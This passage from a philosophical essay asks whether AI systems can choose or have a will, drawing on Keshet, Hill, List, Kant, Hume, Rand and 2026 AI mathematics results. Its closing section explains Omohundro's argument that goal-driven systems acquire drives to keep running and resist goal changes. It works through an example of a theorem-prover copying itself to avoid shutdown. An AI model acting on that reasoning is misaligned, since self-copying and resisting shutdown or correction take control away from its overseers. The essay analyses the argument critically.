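Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, concludes that this kind of variation isn't choice. Randomness makes an output harder to predict without making the system its author. That is right, but McCarthy and List can agree, because neither thinks choice consists in a random draw. List avoids alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, and he still chooses it. The booking agent could also compare dates at a temperature of zero, without random sampling. A random draw might settle a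 tie between two dates, but it wouldn't make the rest of the process a choice.

### Keshet: commitment and ownership

Keshet's main argument is about moral responsibility:

1. Only agents that can commit themselves are morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being such an agent is the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
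4. Systems based on transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor actions of their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

"Intentionality" here means being *about* something. When someone sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog there," the thought is about the dog and means something to the person thinking it. Keshet calls this *intrinsic* intentionality. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong number is only faulty.

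He explains ownership by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives someone with one who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver's act expresses a commitment, even if a bad one, and we can demand a justification for it. The person having the seizure has made no commitment.

The chess program also fails by these standards, since its numbers are about knights and bishops only because programmers and players interpret them that way. The booking agent is a harder case because it acts on "Tuesday", whereas a thermometer does nothing with its reading. The agent uses "Tuesday" to search the calendar and fill in the form, and it corrects the booking if the confirmation gives another day. Keshet could reply that "Tuesday" still means something only to the patient and the hospital, whatever the agent does with it.

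### Whether next-token training describes these models

To support his fourth premise, Keshet describes how models are trained. Training adjusts a model to predict the next token in human text. At each step, the model receives the true earlier tokens rather than its own predictions, a method called *teacher forcing*. He says that sampling plays no part in training, and that the training objective reflects regularities in language, not truth.

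This is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it leaves out later ones. *Interrogating artificial agency* points out that ChatGPT's training also included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero also generate their own attempts during training and are rewarded for right answers, even if they reached them in an unusual way.

Keshet says his argument also covers reasoning models, but he describes only methods that don't require training on outcomes: prompting a model to write out steps, taking the most consistent of several answers, and searching among possible continuations. Many current models learned to reason through such training, so his description is wrong about them. This weakens his claim that statistical patterns govern their behavior *instead of* reasons. Training that rewarded an agent for booking dates that were really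 free would favor any internal process that kept track of which dates were free.

Premise four may still be true. A developer can reward correct bookings without making them matter to the agent, and the developer would still set the standard of correctness. Training on outcomes connects the agent to the world more closely than Keshet allows, but he could accept that and still deny that the agent's words mean anything to it.

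His argument has a similar problem with models that process images and sound. He argues that text-only models lack "grounding" because they connect symbols only with other symbols. He adds that models with other inputs often make little use of them and answer from patterns they learned from text. This shows that their connection with the world is unreliable, not that they lack one.

### Replies to Keshet, and his answers

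Functionalists think a state is a belief because of the job it does. If a state of the booking agent comes from reading the calendar, combines with the goal of an early scan and leads to a booking on Tuesday, it does the job of a belief that Tuesday is free. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, as McCarthy does when he distinguishes a program that compares moves from one that looks them up.

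Keshet also says that even a complex functional structure isn't enough without intrinsic meaning. Yet he allows that intrinsic intentionality may be entirely physical. He therefore needs to explain which physical facts give human thoughts their meaning, and why a transformer couldn't have them.

A compatibilist can argue that an action is free if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but thinks language models don't meet it, because they don't recognize reasons *as* reasons or endorse what they produce. Part of this is easy to check. The agent should consider another day if told that the patient works on Tuesdays, but not if told that the hospital has changed its logo. An agent that passed many such tests would be responsive to reasons to some degree in Kokko's sense. Keshet would also require the agent to understand why work matters. But we can't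 tell whether it understands this just from knowing that it runs on statistical patterns, any more than we can tell whether a person does from a description of their neurons.

Keshet also rejects the intentional stance as evidence. He says that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs may help us predict its behavior without giving it beliefs. This answers Dennett's definition well but is weaker against List, who can ask why the predictions keep working if nothing in the system corresponds to the beliefs.

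Keshet has a stronger point about commitment. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations can hardly stand by what it said. But if an agent with a memory tells the patient on Monday that it will check for cancellations on Friday, and on Friday either checks or explains why it hasn't, it is doing part of what Wallace thought a decision requires. It is harder to tell whether the agent regards the promise as *its own*.

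Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a language model might still be able to choose. Small children choose between toys, though they aren't responsible for much. His argument doesn't rule out an AI that settles on an option, acts on it and persists without being responsible for the result.

### Hill: where the wanting would be

The computer scientist Robin Hill doubts that programs have the goals that choosing seems to need. In *Whence Machine Volition?*, Hill writes that the Go-playing program AlphaGo doesn't want to win, and that a neural network doesn't want to learn what a zebra looks like; the code only adjusts numbers. When people say that such systems want things, they are describing the results of what the programmers already wanted.

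To make the problem precise, Hill considers a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a fixed table tells it what to do next, given its current state and the symbol in front of it. Programmers can easily represent a goal in such a machine. Hill wants to find the volition, *V*, from which the goal comes, and rejects each place where it might be:

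- *A state of the machine or an entry in the table.* Something must explain why that state or entry is there.
- *Data on the tape.* This takes for granted the want that needs explaining.
- *A random change to a symbol.* Volition is deliberate, and random changes aren't.
- *A property that emerges from the whole machine.* Hill thinks people outside the machine project such properties onto it.
- *The running of the program.* A Turing machine in the mathematical sense defines actions but doesn't perform them.

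Hill is right that labeling a line of code "GOAL" doesn't create a want. But a similar search of a human brain would also fail. A neuron's state has earlier causes, a random firing isn't deliberate, and a critic could say we project wants onto the whole person. List quotes Dennett's remark that each human cell is "a mindless mechanism". If people have wants anyway, failing to find *V* in any one part of a machine doesn't show that the machine has none. Hill's reason for dismissing emergence would also count against explaining human wants as products of the whole brain.

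Hill's question about where goals come from is more useful. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, while the agents form their own plans and subgoals. For example, a passenger chooses a destination and a driverless taxi finds the route. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and found moves its developers hadn't taught it, but it didn't decide that winning was worthwhile. The booking agent may decide to check for cancellations, but it does so because the patient wanted a scan.

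Chai and Railton don't think agency requires goals to come from outside, and point out that people and other animals revise their final goals. People get their first goals from hunger, parents and other things they never chose, so a goal that came from outside can become a person's own. Nobody has a good test for when this would be true of a machine. If a machine kept a goal when nobody was watching, or defended it against an instruction to drop it, that would show that the machine held the goal firmly, but not that it had chosen it.

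### Choosing an option and starting to think

Chai and Railton treat decision-making and autonomy as separate dimensions of agency, and a system could do well on decision-making and poorly on autonomy. List's conditions mainly concern decision-making, since they apply once a system has options and is selecting one. The booking agent could meet all of them without ever having started to think about scans on its own.

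List considers one version of this objection, that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He answers that such a system has free will while it is making choices, and that its agency is dormant between prompts, like a hibernating animal's. He adds that systems with longer tasks can take some initiative, such as a drone that watches a coastline and responds to threats nobody listed in advance.

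The comparison with hibernation works for free will as List defines it. But Laplane's patients, who couldn't start without a prompt, could have met all three of List's conditions while doing a task someone had given them. Meeting those conditions therefore doesn't show whether a machine can start on its own.

List also doesn't say what directs a system's attention. He requires only that it consider its options in some way, whether slowly and carefully or quickly and instinctively. Suppose the agent never looks at the hospital's second site, where a scan is available this afternoon. Its booking can still pass both tests for a difference-making cause, because the goal of an early scan explains why it booked Tuesday out of the dates it had found. The tests don't cover why it stopped searching, which is where Rand and James would have looked for the will.

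## Whether anything that reasons must also have a will

List's conditions don't include the choice whether to think, which Rand considered the basic choice. If she was right that nobody reasons without making it, a machine that reasons has a will, whether or not its builders intended it to. Aquinas and Kant also connected reason with will, though for other reasons. Hume thought that a being with only reason wouldn't want anything.

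### Aquinas and Kant: from reason to will

Aquinas thought that God and the angels have wills because they have intellects, even though they have no bodies and so no hunger or thirst. In the *Summa theologiae* he argues that everything tends toward what is good for it, according to its nature. A plant does this without knowing anything. *Feel Free*, a First Things review of a book against free will, quotes his example of a sheep that runs from a wolf because instinct makes it judge the wolf dangerous. In a being with an intellect, the tendency toward the good is an intellectual appetite, which Aquinas calls the will.

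The argument needs the premise that everything has a tendency of its own, which is doubtful for machines. Aquinas compares things without knowledge to an arrow, which reaches its target because an archer aims it, and a machine might get its direction from its builders in the same way. He would also have denied that a machine understands anything. His tradition holds, as First Things explains, that matter is incapable of abstract thought, so he could keep his principle even if machines proved theorems. Someone who thinks that a machine can understand has rejected part of his theory, and would need another reason to conclude that the machine wants anything.

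In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant bases his account of the will on reason rather than on natural tendencies. He says that everything in nature follows laws, but only a rational being can act on its *idea* of a law. A stone falls without any idea of the law it follows, whereas a person who has borrowed a book can think that people should keep their promises, and return it for that reason. Working out the act from the principle takes reason, so Kant concludes that the will is nothing other than practical reason, meaning reason applied to what to do.

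This makes the will part of reason, but only of reasoning that can lead to action. A being that could prove theorems and do nothing else would have no will in Kant's sense. In a footnote to his book on religion (1793), Kant also allows that even the most rational being in the world might need desires to move it to act, and might use reason only to work out how to satisfy them. His own view of human beings, however, depends on the premise that reason can move a person without help from desire.

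Kant's second argument applies to judging as well as acting. People who thought an outside influence was producing their judgments could no longer treat those judgments as their own. This resembles Binswanger's argument about determinism and knowledge, but Kant infers that reasoners must *regard* themselves as free, which is easier to defend than the claim that nothing determines what they think.

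Philosophers who draw on Kant disagree about machines. Robert Hanna, who rejects the possibility of "Kantbots", counts free will and practical agency as parts of intelligence, along with consciousness and caring. By this definition anything intelligent has a will, but that leaves open whether something could prove theorems without one. An essay in Aeon takes from Kant and Hegel the idea that freedom makes people unique, then proposes to break freedom into its parts so that engineers might recreate it. This approach is more useful because a machine could have some of the parts.

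### Hume: reason without wanting

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason can discover only relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and matters of fact, such as what causes what. Neither moves anyone who doesn't already want something. His example is a merchant who adds up his account with a customer to find out how much he owes. The merchant pays that amount only because he already wants to pay what he owes and no more. Hume concludes that reason is the "slave of the passions".

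A being with only reason could work out that the medical letter might save its life, yet feel no pull toward opening it. It would also have no motive to work anything out. Hume thought mathematicians need a passion too, the love of truth. He compared it to hunting, where people enjoy the chase but want the game to be worth catching. But he didn't think all reasoning needs a motive. He wrote that nature compels us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel", so a person who sees smoke expects fire without needing a motive.

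Hume's premise is that no belief can move a person by itself. The internalists Holton described deny this, but only for judgments about what to do. Nobody thinks the belief that 17 is prime moves people to act. So Hume's answer is very plausible for reasoning about facts, and more open to dispute for reasoning toward action.

### Rand's premise and three ways out

Rand, unlike Hume, thought that reasoning about facts already needs the will. In one of the passages collected by the Ayn Rand Institute, she says that perception works by itself but "volition begins with the first syllogism". With one further premise, this has a consequence she didn't intend:

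1. Nothing can reason without volition.
2. Some machines reason.
3. So some machines have volition.

Someone who accepts Rand's premise can either accept that the machines have volition or deny that they reason. Anyone who thinks the machines reason but have no volition must give up her premise. When Rand died in 1982, it was easy to say that computers only carried out their programmers' reasoning. The mathematical results AI systems produced in 2026 make this much harder to say.

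### Who chose the problems, and what kept the work going

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, written by a model it hadn't released. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which a program might find by trying one case after another.

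Twenty days later, Anthropic announced an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition has three parts, such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes", and is satisfied if at least one part is true. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) proves that it doesn't have to. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, producing 14 million tokens with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

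People chose the problems in the October manuscripts. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mocks this complaint by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove his strange new identities. But Ramanujan, unlike the model, had picked his own subjects. Anthropic's short account of the 3-SAT result doesn't mention who set the problem.

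In an earlier case, the model had more say. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased model to "take a real stab" at the then unproved Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function related to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Sumner hadn't asked for this result. The model reached it much as a researcher might, by failing at the main problem and noticing that the same ideas solved a related one.

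A person usually started the work. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model then worked by itself, using on average about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Unlike the 3-SAT model, Sumner's model needed encouragement. After it had tried 650 ideas without success, Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped the model get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. The model resembled the patients who work well as long as someone prompts them.

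Rand wrote that a person's will has to be both the mind's self-starter and its driver. In most of these cases, a person was the starter, but the model did nearly all the driving. It decided which approaches to try, dropped the ones that failed and continued for millions of tokens. If her premise covers machines, the starter and the driver can be different, which she didn't expect.

### Whether the machines are reasoning

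Someone who accepts Rand's premise but denies that these systems have volition must say that they don't reason. First Things makes a traditional argument that a machine outputting 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't recognize a truth. Its programmer did, and could have made it output 2 + 2 = 17 instead. That is true of a pocket calculator, but no programmer recognized the truth about 3-SAT before the model found the algorithm. And a system that had learned to write whatever people liked probably wouldn't have produced proofs that pass a computer check.

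Objectivists can say instead that reasoning requires a conscious subject. The Beautiful Prison's *The Metacognition Problem* questions whether there is anyone to whom a mistake matters when an AI system corrects it. In *The AI Doomsday Cult*, Tracinski (2024) argues that people find conscious chatbots plausible because they think of consciousness as a stream of images or data on an inner screen. He says that if consciousness requires direct contact with the world, a chatbot fed internet text isn't conscious.

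This defense is coherent, because Rand thought of reason as awareness of facts, and a proof that nobody understands isn't awareness of anything, any more than a printed page is. But mathematics is an awkward subject for Tracinski, because human mathematicians can also prove a theorem about 3-SAT while looking only at their own notes. He would have to say that their concepts go back to things they once perceived and that the model's don't, even though the model learned its concepts from people who had perceived those things.

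There is also no accepted proof that machines can't reason. Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that mathematicians all accept that no program can solve the halting problem (telling, for every program, whether it will ever stop), but that no similar argument about intelligence is generally accepted. This leaves open whether a machine would be conscious, since it could do everything that intelligence requires without being aware of anything.

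Even if the systems aren't conscious, denying that they reason creates a serious problem for Rand's argument. Her claim that reasoning needs volition was meant to explain how people discover what is true, and why they sometimes fail to. If something that isn't "reasoning" can find new proofs and detect and correct its own errors without volition, then these achievements don't require volition, and her premise would be true mostly because of how she used the word "reasoning".

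### The immortal robot

Another Objectivist reply is that machines have nothing at stake. In her essay "The Objectivist Ethics", Rand asks readers to imagine an "immortal, indestructible robot", which moves and acts but which nothing can change, damage or destroy. She says it could have no values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose. Moen's *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* examines her premise that values depend on life. Her argument is about values, but one can extend it to reasoning. If nothing matters to the robot, it has no reason to make the effort to think, so anything it does that looks like thinking must be automatic.

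Check Your Premises, a website about Rand's philosophy, defends the argument with the example of a robot built to gather stones. The site claims that we can't distinguish the goal of an agent's action from its mere effects without referring to what benefits the agent's life. But suppose someone puts a wall in the robot's way, and it goes around the wall to reach the stones. The robot also leaves tracks in the mud, but it doesn't go back to make new ones when rain washes them away. This difference is a good reason to call the stones its goal and the tracks an effect, and it doesn't depend on what benefits the robot's life. A defender could still say that the goal belongs to whoever built the robot, which was Hill's objection to machine volition.

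Gennady Stolyarov, writing for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, thinks that an indestructible robot with human abilities would still have values. He quotes Rand's statement that achieving life isn't the same as avoiding death. Someone who could never die might still prefer writing a good symphony to a bad one. Rand would ask why the robot should care about either. Stolyarov can answer that a robot with all human abilities would be able to care, but he and Rand disagree about whether anything could care if it could not lose anything.

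Current AI systems aren't much like Rand's robot. The Atlas Society's *Immortality and value* says that she meant it only as an imaginary case, since nothing real supplies its own endless power. Engineers can switch off, retrain or delete a language model. To apply the argument to such a model, an Objectivist must say that deletion isn't a loss *for* the model, just as scrapping a car is no loss for the car. That may well be true of today's models. If so, the important difference between them and us would be that they don't care what happens to them, and whether they can be destroyed wouldn't matter.

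The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith also treats stakes as central. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he distinguishes reckoning, which computers do, from judgment, which requires commitment to the world and a stake in the outcome. But a stake explains why someone bothers to think. It doesn't determine whether one step of their thinking follows from another, so a dying mathematician with nothing left to gain can still follow a proof.

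### Volition in a machine, or reasoning without it

Someone could instead accept that the 2026 systems have volition. They settled on lines of thought and sustained them for a long time, which is much of what volition means in its modest sense. A compatibilist can accept this, but Rand can't, because she thought that a person who focuses could have failed to focus in exactly the same circumstances. The random numbers that help a model pick its next word don't supply that kind of alternative, and Peikoff, in a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, insisted that choice "is not chance". If Rand allowed that ordinary computation can amount to volition, she would have no reason to deny that causes also determine a person's choice to focus.

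The third option is that reasoning doesn't require volition in Rand's sense, and this seems the best of the three. People have to make themselves think because thinking competes with other things they could do. The person with the letter has dread, arriving guests and an electricity bill competing for their attention. A model set to work on a 3-SAT problem has none of these, and training has made it likely to continue. On this view, Rand noticed something true about human beings and mistook it for a requirement of reason. Objectivists could keep much of her theory by limiting it to human beings, since she was nearly always writing about them.

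Even so, a search that runs for millions of tokens needs something to divide up the effort, though it takes very little to see that one line of a proof follows from another. The models that kept abandoning correct lines of thought show that a system can have the right idea and still fail because it doesn't persist with it. Long stretches of reasoning therefore seem to need a function that sustains and directs them. One may call this function volition, but nothing about it suggests a power to begin things without a cause.

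### What a proof checker can know

Binswanger would object that a mind whose every thought had such causes couldn't know anything, because the causes might have nothing to do with the truth. But a process can be fully determined and still depend on the truth. One example is proof checking in Lean, the programming language that OpenAI and Anthropic used for their proofs. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. The kernel always gives the same result for the same code and can't choose to be careful, yet it accepts a valid proof because the steps are valid, and it would reject the proof if one of them weren't.

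Binswanger could reply that the kernel doesn't *know* the theorem, and that a person who relies on the kernel must still choose to check that it deserves their trust. The kernel establishes that the code proves the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians meant when they posed the problem.

Sometimes that comparison is easy. Leech and colleagues describe one of OpenAI's theorems about the zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so a mathematician can read it and see what the kernel has checked. For Anthropic's 3-SAT proof, AI models compared the formal version with the printed one, according to a passage from the company's paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written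 ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

The checker therefore establishes the formal theorem even if nobody looks at the result. For a person to know the theorem, they must also understand the statement and have good reason to trust the kernel. Binswanger is right about that, but his argument also requires the person's checking to be undetermined. Two reviewers might both read the nine lines carefully, compare them with the definition and run the kernel again. The first could have skimmed instead, even with exactly the same history, while the second was too conscientious for skimming to be possible. Anyone hiring a reviewer would prefer the second, and it is hard to see why only the first would know that the theorem is true.

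### Omohundro: goals that lead to other goals

A system that only reasons about facts can stop when it reaches a conclusion, but reasoning about what to do starts from a goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would acquire others that nobody had given it: to keep running, obtain more resources and prevent people from changing its original goal. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while it is off.

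Suppose a system's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible:

1. It expects to prove 10 more theorems if it keeps running.
2. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it proves any, so its expected total is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. It could copy itself to another computer, which would remove the risk but use up the time it needs for one theorem. Its expected total would then be 9.
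4. Since 9 is more than 8, it copies itself.

It would resist a change of goal for a similar reason. It would evaluate the change by its current goal, and if engineers made it prefer chess, it would prove fewer theorems.

The argument applies only to systems that consider actions in the world and have goals beyond the present task. A model whose only goal is to answer one question in the next three hours loses nothing if someone switches it off afterward. Omohundro also presented these drives as tendencies that designers could counteract. Where the argument applies, it reverses Rand's view that things can have value only for a being whose life is at stake. The theorem-prover has a stake in surviving only because it already values theorems.

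Hill names Omohundro as one of the few writers who predict that superintelligent machines will actually want things, and reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom as assuming that having a goal amounts to volition. Omohundro can explain a system's further goals, which follow from its first goal and some beliefs about the world, but the first goal still comes from whoever built or instructed the system. The four steps don't require the system to choose a goal against its own evaluation or to adopt one for no reason.

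Omohundro's argument also depends on the system acting on its conclusions. A program could do the same arithmetic, print the result and stop, and a person with adynamia could follow every step and still not act. So the argument explains why a system would pursue more goals, but not how it can settle on an option and start, which it must already be able to do. A system with this ability might start doing things that no one had prompted it to do. Hobbes would call that a will, but Scotus wouldn't, because the system's goal and beliefs would already have determined what it did.
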